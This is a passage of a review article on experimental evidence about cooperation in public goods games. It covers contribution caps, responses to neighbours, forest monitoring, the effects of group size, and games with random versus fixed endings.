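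With the binding cap, contributions climbed for ten rounds and stayed high until the last one. From round 10 to round 19, they were clearly higher than in the other two conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other. Players earned 2,643 points on average under the cap, 2,280 with a target and 2,274 in the ordinary game. A player in a group where nobody contributed would have earned 2,000. Because the cap takes ten rounds to reach 100, members of a fully cooperative group could have earned at most 2,930 each under it. The capped groups therefore achieved about 69 percent of the possible gain over 2,000, compared with 23 percent for groups in the ordinary game, whose members could have earned 3,200 each by giving everything from the start.

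The target failed partly because 45 percent of participants gave more than the suggested 10 points in the first round, which free riders could exploit immediately. Among groups where everyone gave something in round one, the first shortfall typically came in round 5 with a target and in round 15 with a cap.

In this experiment, the response to the whole group sustained contributions. One person's shortfall lowered the limit on what all four members could give. Withdrawing contributions in an ordinary group also affects every member, but here everyone withdrew by the same amount at the same time. If somebody gives nothing, the limit falls to zero for one round, then returns to 10 because nobody can fall short of zero. Some rules in the evolutionary models also restart cooperation after a pause.

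Better coordination may not be the only reason the cap worked. It also kept early contributions small, so people could test one another before risking much. Testing a cap that rises on a fixed schedule, whatever people contribute, would show how much this mattered. Ozono and colleagues recognize that one stubborn defector can keep the group from reaching high contributions, and they suggest letting the cap rise when, say, 90 percent of members meet it. That would protect large groups from a single defector, but it would also let a few people free ride safely, as lenient thresholds do.

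### Responding to neighbours

Members of a large group can avoid this problem if they can respond to some of the others individually. Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016), in *Think global, act local*, recruited 646 people online for 20-round public goods games in groups that averaged 39 members. Each player received 20 units per round, and the game doubled contributions before sharing them equally. After each round, players played a prisoner's dilemma with each of two fixed neighbours, where they could pay 6 units to give the neighbour 18.

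Players in the treatment condition saw what their two neighbours had given to the group before deciding whether to help them, while players in the control condition did not see this. Contributions fell by about a third of a unit per round in the control condition. They showed no significant decline in the treatment condition, where they averaged 5.7 units more than in the control.

Treatment players helped neighbours who had given less to the group about 20 percentage points less often than control players helped their neighbours, but they did not help high contributors more than usual. Low contributors who lost one neighbour's help did not change how much they gave, while those who lost both neighbours' help gave about 2 units more in the next round. High contributors were less likely to cut back when their neighbours helped them.

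Players' responses to individuals were clearly responsible here, because nobody knew what the whole group had given. These responses also gave players a strong incentive to contribute. Giving all 20 units in a group of 39 cost a player about 19 units after counting their own share of the return, while losing the help of both neighbours cost 36. The result therefore depends on people having valuable relationships outside the public good and being willing to put them at risk.

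In this first experiment, only the treatment group saw anyone else's contributions, so that information alone could have affected how much they gave. Hauser and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with a 1,000-person public goods game, in which each player had one partner for the prisoner's dilemma. Control players now saw what one random person had given, but could not reward or punish that person. Contributions again fell in the control condition and held steady in the treatment condition, although the average difference was only 1.5 units.

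Contributions can fall even when people do not see others free ride. In the control condition of the first experiment, players never learned what the group contributed, so they could not match it, and they did not adjust their own contributions to how their neighbours treated them. They still gave less over time. Perhaps they became more pessimistic without evidence, thought more carefully about the payoffs or lost interest.

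### Watching the forest

Groups that manage a real resource can combine both kinds of response. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a forest. They measured conditional cooperation with a public goods experiment, surveyed members about how much they monitored the forest, and compared the results with the state of the forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests better. Monitoring, which takes time and effort, was a key way conditional cooperators enforced cooperation.

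A matcher who could respond only to the group would react to a damaged forest by taking more from it, whereas someone who patrols can catch rule-breakers and leave the others alone. The share of conditional cooperators was not randomly assigned, so the comparison alone cannot show that they caused the success. Living in a successful group may also make people more cooperative.

In a later paper on the interdependence of formal rules and civic capital, Rustagi looked for effects where enforcement should matter most. Outcomes were better for young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but not for conifers, which cattle avoid. Rustagi found that good outcomes required both formal rules and civic-minded members who enforced them. Enforcement deterred free riders and made people more optimistic about what others would contribute, which gave the matchers a reason to keep contributing.

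## How group size affects contributions in experiments

Most of the experiments described so far used groups of three to five people. An experimenter who wants to study larger groups faces the same choice as the modellers, between holding the marginal return r/n fixed and holding the multiplier r fixed. Suppose a group with a multiplier of 2 grows from 4 members to 40:

| For each token a member gives | Group of 4 | Group of 40, marginal return fixed | Group of 40, multiplier fixed |
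|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal return | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Net cost to the giver | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Total gain to the others | 1.5 | 19.5 | 1.95 |
| Each member receives if everyone gives one | 2 | 20 | 2 |

Both designs change the consequences of giving as well as the number of people. With a fixed marginal return, giving in the larger group costs the same but does 13 times as much good. With a fixed multiplier, it costs almost twice as much and does only slightly more good.

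### Ten rounds at a fixed marginal return

In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of 4 and 10. They concluded that larger groups contributed less if the marginal return fell as the group grew, but that group size by itself made no difference. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. In *Cooperation in Small Groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) reanalysed the earlier data and ran a new experiment that included pairs. In all three experiments, groups stayed together for ten rounds. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of what members could have given.

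| Experiment | Marginal return | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.30 | | | 13% | | 29% | | |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.30 | | | 18% | | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.30 | | | 11% | 23% | | | |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | | | 50% | | 46% | | |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | | | 43% | | 44% | 39% | 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 72% | 55% | 65% | 49% | | | |

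At a marginal return of 0.30, larger groups gave more in every experiment, though groups of 100 gave no more than groups of 40. At 0.75, group size made little difference in the first two experiments, but in the third, pairs gave the most and groups of eight the least.

The way Isaac and colleagues rewarded their students may have exaggerated the increase at a marginal return of 0.30. A laboratory could not hold 100 people, so most students logged on once every few days and earned up to 3 points on their course grade, depending on where their earnings fell between the lowest and highest possible for their group. The highest possible earnings rise steeply with group size, so giving reduced a student's points much less in a large group. At 0.30, a student who gave everything instead of nothing in all ten rounds lost 1.3 points in a group of 4 but only 0.07 in a group of 100. The software also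 recorded missed decisions as contributions of zero. In later rounds at 0.30, as many as 60 percent of decisions were missing in groups of 4, compared with about 40 percent in groups of 100.

The direction of the effect is still well supported. Isaac and colleagues paid cash in three sessions with 40 people, each held in a single sitting, and contributions were even higher than in the sessions that gave course credit. Nosenzo and colleagues also paid cash and found that groups of eight gave twice as much as groups of four.

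Nosenzo and colleagues found that, at a marginal per capita return of 0.75, contributions started at about three quarters of the maximum in groups of every size, then held fairly steady in pairs and fell fastest in groups of eight. One explanation is that a single free rider can ruin cooperation among people who match one another, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. If a fifth of people are free riders, 64 percent of pairs but only 17 percent of groups of eight have none. An exact matcher paired with a free rider stops contributing after one round. In a group of eight with one free rider, the seven exact matchers reduce their contributions by a seventh each round. Cooperation therefore fades in most groups of eight but lasts in most pairs.

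An experiment by Carpenter, included in the review by Nosenzo and colleagues, fits this account. Carpenter formed new groups every round, so no group could build up or lose cooperation over time. Groups of ten gave more than groups of five at returns of both 0.375 (54 percent against 37) and 0.75 (70 percent against 50). The larger benefit may therefore encourage people to give at high returns too, and the faster decline in lasting groups may hide this effect. However, the experiment had few independent sessions, and a single-round experiment by Goeree and colleagues found slightly lower contributions in groups of four than in pairs.

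### Holding the multiplier fixed

Some of these groups had the same multiplier despite their different sizes. Four players at 0.75 and ten players at 0.30 both have a multiplier of 3. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) compared a group of 100 with a group of 1,000, holding the multiplier at 10 in both. Volunteers in Spain made one decision a day for 14 days, knowing only that the game would last at most 20 days. Average contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable, starting at a little under half the maximum and eventually declining.

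A calculation by Isaac and colleagues helps to make sense of these comparisons. They asked how much the others must give, on average, for each token a player gives, if that player is to do as well as when nobody gives anything. The answer is

(n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

This is also the lowest continuation probability at which the strictest threshold can deter a lone defector, according to Choi and Huhh's condition.

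| Multiplier | Group sizes | Others must give, per token | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 and 40 | 0.78 and 0.83 | Low in both |
| 3 | 4 and 10 | 0.11 and 0.26 | 43% and 26% |
| 10 | 100 and 1,000 | 0.09 and 0.10 | No clear difference |
| 30 | 40 and 100 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 39% and 40% |

Contributions clearly dropped only where the break-even level rose substantially, so it is too simple to say that larger groups give less when the multiplier is fixed. At a multiplier of 3, growing from 4 to 10 members removes most of the giver's own return, but in a group of 100 that return is already so small that adding members barely reduces it.

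The same measure also fits the rise in contributions at 0.30, where the break-even level falls from 0.78 in groups of 4 to 0.06 in groups of 40. It does not fit the results at 0.75, where the level falls from 0.33 in pairs to 0.05 in groups of 8, yet the pairs gave more. The measure describes how easily cooperation can pay off, but does not measure how hard it is to keep a group cooperating.

### Groups that play once

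In a one-round game, people don't have to sustain cooperation over time. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) gave American online workers 10 cents each and set the marginal return at 0.5. The 62 people in groups of 4 contributed 3.9 cents on average, and the 66 in groups of 40 contributed 6.9 cents. The share who gave nothing was 48 percent in groups of 4 and 21 percent in groups of 40. All of them had correctly answered questions about which choice was best for themselves and which was best for the others.

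By contrast, larger groups cooperated less in an n-person prisoner's dilemma, where a player could give up 10 cents so that the other players would share 30 cents. The giver got nothing back, so both the cost of giving and its total benefit stayed the same as the group grew, which neither version of the public goods game allows. In pairs, 41 percent of people cooperated, compared with 26 percent in groups of eleven. This difference was only just statistically significant, and since the experiment tested no sizes in between, it may be due more to something particular to pairs than to an effect of large groups.

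Two motives together can explain these results. One is concern for the group's total earnings, which gives people more reason to contribute in the larger public goods game, where each cent earns the others 19.5 cents instead of the 1.5 it earns them in the smaller one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gift is worth 30 cents to the others whatever the group size, so this motive predicts no change.

Inequality aversion explains the fall in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If everyone else cooperates, a defector in a pair finishes 40 cents ahead of the partner, but a defector in a group of eleven finishes only 13 cents ahead of each other member. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a player will cooperate in the pair if β is above 0.25, but in the group of eleven only if β is above 0.77. In the public goods game, the threshold is 0.5 at both sizes. Barcelo and Capraro prefer a model with a single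 motive, in which people forecast how well they would do by acting as one group. This model correctly predicts the direction of both effects, but it predicts no contributions in groups of four and no cooperation in groups of eleven, far below the amounts observed.

### Benefits that level off

Many public goods stop improving once enough people have contributed. In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) tested such a good with 1,195 online workers in groups of 12 sizes, from 3 to 100. Cooperating meant giving up 10 cents to add 5 cents to everyone's payment, but cooperators beyond the tenth added nothing. Cooperation was highest in groups of 15. According to the fitted lines, it rose by about 22 percentage points between groups of 3 and 15, then fell by about 15 points between groups of 15 and 100.

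The evidence for this peak is weaker than it looks. Capraro and Barcelo fitted separate lines on either side of the highest point after they had seen where it was, which makes a rise and fall easier to find. A standard test for a curve found no significant one. Once benefits level off, a lower percentage of cooperators also need not mean that people are less generous. Ten cooperators are two thirds of a group of 15 but only a tenth of a group of 100, and a generous person in the larger group could reasonably decide that an extra contribution would be wasted.

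Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, looked for the same peak by asking each person to choose whether to cooperate at each of eight group sizes, from 5 to 40. The benefit stopped growing at 10 cooperators for half of the participants and at 20 for the other half. Cooperation did not peak, and the point where the benefit stopped growing made no difference to it. Among the 107 people who finished, the odds of cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of 5. About half of the participants defected every time, and just under a tenth always cooperated.

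This study also has a serious weakness, because everyone began with groups of 40 and worked down to groups of 5, with two weeks between decisions. If people became less cooperative over those months, larger groups would appear to cooperate more. Such a decline could also have hidden a real fall in cooperation from groups of 15 to groups of 40. Almost half of those who signed up never finished, although the dropouts had cooperated about as often as the others. Neither study settles whether middle-sized groups cooperate most.

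### What these results mean for reactive strategies

In these single-round games, as in the study of groups of 5 to 40, participants learned what others had done only after making all their own decisions. They could not react to others' choices, so the results measure how much people value the benefit and what they expect others to do. The results cannot show whether a threshold or proportional rule would sustain cooperation in a large group.

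People do not necessarily expect less cooperation from others as groups grow. *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?* describes a trust dilemma, a game in which cooperating is the best choice for a player who is confident that the others will cooperate. Between 66 and 72 percent of people cooperated in groups of 4 to 100, with no clear trend by group size.

Players in ten-round games can react to earlier contributions, and they seem to care about how many rounds remain. Isaac and colleagues had experienced players in groups of ten play for 40 or 60 rounds. Contributions fell more slowly in the longer games, so people gave more in round 40 of 60 than in round 40 of 40. This suggests that some of them contributed to influence later rounds. But averages over a whole game combine this motive with generosity and initial optimism, so a difference between small and large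 groups could come from a change in any of the three.

The information players receive about one another also affects what they can react to. Pereda and colleagues told some groups of 100 only the average contribution, and others how many people had given each amount. In groups shown only the average, contributions clustered around it. In groups shown only the distribution, players had split by about the sixth round into those who gave everything and those who gave nothing, although this did not reduce total contributions. Two groups shown both behaved differently from each other under identical conditions.

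Threshold rules depend on the number of contributors, so players who use them need to see the full distribution of contributions, not just the average. An average of half the maximum could mean that half of the members gave everything or that all of them gave half. The split into two camps resembles what people with different thresholds might do, but it could also come from imitation.

The same experiment used a statistical test to estimate roughly how many people responded to the group, by checking whether the group's past contributions helped predict a person's next one. They did for 31 percent of people in the group of 100 that saw averages, but for only 7 percent in the group of 1,000, where chance alone would produce about 5 percent. People may stop responding when a group is very large. The low figure could also arise because the average of a thousand contributions barely changes from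 day to day, which leaves little to respond to, and because 14 decisions per person are too few for a sensitive test.

### Whether matching itself changes

The most direct evidence comes from the strategy method. In *Conditional cooperation and group size*, Li and Noussair (2023) had 66 students in Arizona fill in contribution tables for groups of 2, 4 and 8, with a marginal return of 0.7 and no feedback in between.

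| | Group of 2 | Group of 4 | Group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Free riders | 26% | 18% | 17% |
| Hump-shaped | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| Other | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Average unconditional contribution, out of 20 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Two thirds of the students were the same type of contributor at all three group sizes. Unconditional contributions rose by almost half from pairs to groups of eight, while the share of conditional cooperators barely changed. Li and Noussair infer that conditional cooperators correctly expected others to contribute more in the larger groups.

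Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, first compared groups of 3 and 9 at marginal returns of 0.4 and 0.8, with 936 people. They then compared groups of 3 and 30 with the multiplier fixed at 1.2 or 2.4, using another 1,200 people. The mix of types was very similar throughout. Differences in contributions came mostly from what people expected others to give, and those expectations rose with the marginal return but not with group size. That last result conflicts with Li and Noussair's explanation, though in both studies group size had little effect on who was a conditional cooperator.

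The strategy method gives people weaker incentives to answer carefully in large groups. In the usual version, each member's table has a one in three chance of affecting payments in a group of 3, but a one in thirty chance in a group of 30. People might fill in a table carelessly, or try to look generous, if it is unlikely to affect payments. Gächter and Marino Fages therefore also used a version in which the table and the unconditional contribution were equally likely to count at every group size. The results were similar, so weak incentives probably do not explain why the types look stable.

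Even if the mix of types stays the same, behaviour can change with group size, because people can respond less strongly to others' contributions in a large group and still be conditional cooperators. *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* reports a small change of this kind in a prisoner's dilemma that participants played with one group member at a time while the group gained and lost members. Participants copied that partner's previous choice 70 percent of the time overall. As the group grew, they cooperated more but copied slightly less often. They were responding to individuals, so this does not show how people respond to a group total.

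There is little evidence on matching in large groups. Gächter and Marino Fages knew of only one earlier study that had used this method to compare types outside groups of three and four, and its groups had five and seven members. The new experiments used games played only once, and their tables listed only the others' average contribution. The results suggest that people are about as willing to match an average in a group of 30 as in a group of 3. They do not show whether someone who keeps contributing when three of four others do would also need 30 of 40 others to contribute, or far fewer. The threshold models make very different predictions in these two cases.

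## Whether an open-ended future sustains cooperation in groups

In most of the experiments so far, people knew which round would be the last. A selfish player has no reason to contribute in that round. If everyone expects defection in the last round, contributing in the round before cannot encourage later cooperation, so a selfish player has no reason to contribute then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters can avoid a known last round by continuing the game after each round with probability w, as in the models, so there is always a chance that the others will respond to a defection.

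### Why a random ending allows cooperation without guaranteeing it

The simplest strategy that uses this chance is grim trigger, in which a player contributes until anyone defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Without errors, it is equivalent to the strictest threshold rule, so in the five-player game with r = 3, contributing gives a higher total payoff than defecting whenever w is above 1/6. No strategy punishes a defector more harshly, so no other strategy can make full cooperation worthwhile if grim trigger cannot.

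Many other outcomes are just as stable, though. If everyone else always defects, defecting is the best reply at any w. Four members of the group can also contribute while the fifth free rides, as long as each of the four would stop if another did. Each contributor then earns 14 a round and could earn 18 once by defecting, so the arrangement holds if w is at least 2/9. More generally, the folk theorem shows that if the future matters enough, players can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each of them more than they could secure alone.

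So a player can use the theory to work out when cooperation is possible, but not whether the others will try it. Suppose a player is choosing between grim trigger and constant defection and thinks that the others are doing the same. Trying to cooperate earns the player less in the first round, and more later only if the others try too. It is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that each of the others will cooperate is above some minimum. When that minimum is below one half, economists call cooperation "risk dominant", meaning that a player should try it even if each other player is as likely to defect as to cooperate.

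### What experiments with pairs found

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers on the two-player prisoner's dilemma. A longer expected future increased cooperation, but mostly among people who had already played several games. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising w from about 0.1 to 0.9 would add 14 percentage points to first-round cooperation in people's first game and 61 points in their fifteenth. By the seventh game, 49 percent of people opened by cooperating where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent where it could not. Cooperation was common only where the belief needed was well below one half. Where it was above one half, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played once. People seemed to learn what to expect from one another, since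 those whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 points more likely to cooperate with the next one.

### Adding players

In a group, a player has to form a belief about several people at once. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, tested how much this matters with a game in which cooperation succeeds only if everybody cooperates. A player's payoff depends on his or her own choice and on whether all the others cooperated:

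| | All others cooperate | At least one other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, high cost | $20 | $2 |
| Defect, high cost | $29 | $11 |
| Cooperate, low cost | $20 | $10 |
| Defect, low cost | $21 | $11 |

Cooperating costs $9 in the high-cost version and $1 in the low-cost version, whatever the others do. Full cooperation earns each player $9 a round more than full defection. With w at 3/4, players can expect three more rounds after the first, so a successful attempt to establish full cooperation is worth $27 over those rounds. The attempt therefore pays if the chance that all the others will cooperate is at least 9/27, or one third, in the high-cost version and 1/27 in the low-cost version.

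Let x be the cost of cooperating divided by the gain from full cooperation, which makes it 1 or 1/9 here. The chance needed is then (1 − w)x/w. If a player thinks that each of the n − 1 others will cooperate with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them will is pⁿ⁻¹. Trying pays if p is at least

((1 − w)x/w)^(1/(n − 1)).

In a public goods game, x = (1 − r/n)/(r − 1), and with this value the expression equals the evolutionary critical share for the strictest threshold.

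At the high cost, a player in a pair needs to believe there is a 0.33 probability that the other will cooperate, while a player in a group of four needs a probability of 0.69 for each of the other three. At a cost of $1, the required probability is 0.33 in a group of four and 0.69 in a group of ten. Boczoń and colleagues chose these four conditions so that each probability would occur once at each cost. If the formula is right, conditions with the same required probability should produce the same level of cooperation, because the lower cost exactly offsets the larger group.

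They also considered that players might think of the others as a block who will all cooperate or all defect. In that case only the cost should matter, not the number of players.

The 252 participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each played 20 games, with a new random group every time, and learned after each round only whether all the others had cooperated. These are the results for the last five games:

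| | 2 players, high cost | 4 players, high cost | 4 players, low cost | 10 players, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief needed in each other player | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Cooperation in first rounds | 50% | 3.5% | 79% | 36% |
| Cooperation in later rounds | 45% | 0.6% | 41% | 18% |
| Prediction for later rounds from two-player data | 37% | 16% | 37% | 16% |
| Later rounds in which a player saw all others cooperate | 45% | 0% | 29% | 0% |

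Adding players at the same cost sharply reduced cooperation, so people did not treat the others as a block. In later rounds, pairs at the high cost and groups of four at the low cost cooperated about equally often, as the formula predicts. Groups of ten cooperated at close to the rate that the two-player experiments suggested. The exception was the high-cost group of four, where cooperation almost vanished. Boczoń and colleagues attributed this to discouragement, because cooperating there was expensive and practically every attempt failed.

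No participant in a group of ten ever saw all nine others cooperate, so the 18 percent figure for those groups counts attempts that earned nobody anything. Groups of ten succeeded no more often than the high-cost groups of four.

Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size without warning halfway through some high-cost sessions. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation immediately rose from 18 to 60 percent and stayed there. When pairs became groups of four, people kept cooperating at first but gradually gave up, and the rate had fallen to 17 percent by the last game. The same people therefore cooperated at very different rates depending on group size, and they needed to experience failure before adjusting to a larger group but not to a smaller one.

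### Why opening moves fit the formula less well

First-round cooperation was 29 points higher in low-cost groups of four than in high-cost pairs, and 32 points higher in groups of ten than in high-cost groups of four. If only the belief needed for cooperation mattered, these rates should also have been equal within each matching pair of conditions.

One reason is probably that a failed attempt to cooperate costs so little in the low-cost version. A player who thinks each other player has only a 20 percent chance of cooperating should, under the formula, defect in both a high-cost pair and a low-cost group of four. Cooperating anyway loses $3.60 on average in the pair and 78 cents in the group of four. Curious, careless or generous players will try cooperating more often when it costs less. Boczoń and colleagues found more players who cooperated unconditionally at the low cost, and they think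 concern for others may explain part of the difference. A slight tendency to see the others as a block could also contribute a little. In their best-fitting model, players did this only 9 percent of the time in first rounds and 3 percent in later ones.

Cooperation in later rounds depends on whether those attempts succeed, which is harder in larger groups. If everyone who cooperates in round one is using grim trigger, cooperation continues only in groups where everyone cooperated in that round. At the first-round rates in the table, that would happen in 25 percent of the pairs and 39 percent of the low-cost groups of four, even though a far larger share of people in the groups of four were willing to try. In groups of ten it would happen about three times in 100,000. With two players, willingness and success rise and fall together, so the earlier experiments could not show whether the formula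 predicts willingness or success.

### What talking does

If people fail to cooperate because they doubt that others will, they should cooperate once they can remove that doubt. Boczoń and colleagues tested this in the high-cost group of four, where cooperation had almost disappeared. Participants played ten games without communicating, then could exchange free-form messages with their group before each of the next ten. First-round cooperation rose to 99 percent, and cooperation in later rounds rose to 81 percent.

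In other sessions, w was 1/2 instead of 3/4, so players could expect only one more round after the first. Even a player who was certain that the other three would cooperate could then expect only to break even by cooperating, giving up $9 for an expected $9 later. Participants could chat in these sessions too, but only 30 percent cooperated in the first round and 4 percent later on.

So talking helped people reach an outcome that was already in their interest, and did little when it was not. If the messages had worked mainly by making people more generous, they should also have helped more in the shorter games. Boczoń and colleagues could not tell whether the messages worked by stating intentions, by showing that the others understood the game, or by making strangers easier to trust. They also tested chat only in groups of four. Groups of ten or forty might find it much harder to reach an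 agreement and believe in it.

### When every contribution counts

A group depends more on its least cooperative member under the unanimity rule than in a public goods game. Suppose one of four members defects. In the high-cost unanimity game, each of the other three earns $2 by continuing to cooperate and would earn $11 if all three stopped, so it makes sense for them to give up at the first defection. In a public goods game with c = 10 and r = 2, they would do worse by giving up, because each earns 5 by continuing to contribute and 0 if all three stop.

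Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) point out, in an earlier version of *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, that the belief formula stays the same when payoffs rise with each additional cooperator, provided that cooperating has a fixed cost and any defection ends cooperation. The second condition is doubtful in public goods games, where people have good reason to tolerate a defector or two.

Tolerating defectors creates its own difficulty, as the models of lenient thresholds showed. Boczoń and colleagues produced a version of this difficulty when they relaxed their rule so that a group of four succeeded if any two members cooperated. Under this rule, a player gains from cooperating only if exactly one of the other three does. At the high cost, cooperating isn't worthwhile whatever the player believes about the others, even though two cooperators should be easier to get from a group of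 four than from a group of two.

These groups succeeded in 25.5 percent of rounds, compared with 36 percent for pairs. Individuals cooperated 22.7 percent of the time. If four people each cooperated independently at that rate, two or more would cooperate in 22 percent of rounds. The groups did only slightly better than that, which suggests that they rarely settled who would cooperate and who would free ride. High-cost groups that needed all four members to cooperate never succeeded, although the theory predicted that they would do better than these groups. The theory therefore probably overstates how badly groups do when they don't need every member to cooperate.

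Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment is closer to a public goods game, because a player's payoff rises with the share of the others who cooperate. Participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, in games that lasted 60 seconds on average. Even without a unanimity rule, cooperation fell steadily from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more with practice, but groups of four or more did not.

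The computer updated the game every tenth of a second, which makes w about 0.998. If people could react that quickly, cooperation should have been easy in all of these groups. With the basic payoffs, the belief needed would be 0.002 in a pair and 0.45 in a group of nine. But people cannot react in a tenth of a second. If they take three seconds to notice a defection and respond, the belief needed rises to 0.05 in a pair and 0.69 in a group of nine, which is as high as in the high-cost group of four in Pittsburgh.

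Martínez-Martínez and Normann also let some participants use a slider to cooperate partially, which strongly reduced cooperation. They had thought that people might build trust in small steps, but partial cooperation seemed to escalate conflict instead. This counts against the view that graded responses sustain reciprocity, at least when people can adjust continuously and see only the group's average.

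### Random endings compared with fixed ones

None of these experiments shows what would have happened if the same groups had known when the game would end. In *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017) compared games with a known end to games with a random one, and also varied the return on contributions. People gave more when the return was higher. As people gained experience, their contributions dropped much more sharply in the final round of games with a known end than in games with a random one. But the study found no consistent evidence that the type of ending affected contributions overall.

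The results may have differed between the study's groups of two and its groups of four. Kawamura and Tse (2021), in *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, cite the study as finding higher contributions under a random ending in groups of four. They also cite an experiment by Tan and Wei that found no significant difference. Evidence from two-player games is also mixed. Dal Bó found more cooperation with a random ending than with a fixed one of the same expected length, but Bigoni and colleagues found less when players could act continuously.

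Lugovskyy and colleagues' result is compatible with the one from Pittsburgh. Even in games with a fixed end, people contribute a good deal in early rounds, whether because they want to match others, are confused or hope to influence others. A random ending removes the point at which a selfish player no longer has a reason to contribute, but it does not make that player more confident that the others will cooperate. The Pittsburgh experiment suggests that groups usually fail because players lack that confidence.

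An older experiment by Jane Sell and Rick Wilson supports this reading. According to Kawamura and Tse, a higher continuation probability increased contributions to a public good in that experiment only when participants were required to use grim trigger. It made no difference when participants could respond as they liked, presumably because they could not count on others to punish a defection.

### The strategies people choose

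In pairs, most people use constant defection, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that these three simple strategies together accounted for at least 70 percent of strategies in 11 of the 17 conditions for which researchers had estimated them. Much less is known about groups. Kawamura and Tse studied 172 students in Japan, who played public goods games in groups of four with a marginal return of 0.5. In the first five games, participants chose round by round. In the later games, they wrote down a full plan beforehand, with an opening move and a response to each of the eight possible combinations of their own last choice and the number of others who had contributed.

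The researchers used four continuation probabilities and compared people who scored above and below average on a test of abstract reasoning. This table shows how often each group contributed when choosing round by round, adjusted for age, gender and field of study. The belief needed is calculated with the formula above.

| w | Belief needed | First round, higher scorers | First round, lower scorers | All rounds, higher scorers | All rounds, lower scorers |
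|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 24% | 40% | 21% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 26% | 33% | 23% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 45% | 40% | 30% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 49% | 39% | 28% | 19% |

Higher scorers contributed in the first round about twice as often at w = 0.9 as at w = 0.4, while lower scorers barely changed. The longer future raised contributions over the whole game much less, because those first contributions often did not lead to lasting cooperation. The table may understate the effect on experienced groups, since participants had played only five games at this point and, in pairs, the effect of a longer future grows greatly with experience.

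Their written plans help explain the decline. At every continuation probability, more than half of the plans were fully non-cooperative, meaning that a group whose members all followed such a plan would end up in complete defection. Fully cooperative plans, which would sustain full contributions if everyone in the group followed them, were most common among higher scorers at w = 0.9, where they made up 32 percent of plans. Most of these were lenient, with 26 percent of the higher scorers' plans being cooperative and tolerating one or two defectors. Few people who wanted to cooperate therefore planned to use grim trigger, the strategy on which the belief formula is based.

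Their leniency makes sense in this game. If half of all players are willing to cooperate, a cooperator in a group of four has a one in eight chance that all three others are willing, but a one in two chance that at least two are. Three contributors still profit, so someone who tolerates one defector can sustain cooperation in four times as many groups as someone who tolerates none. However, the defector then has no reason to change.
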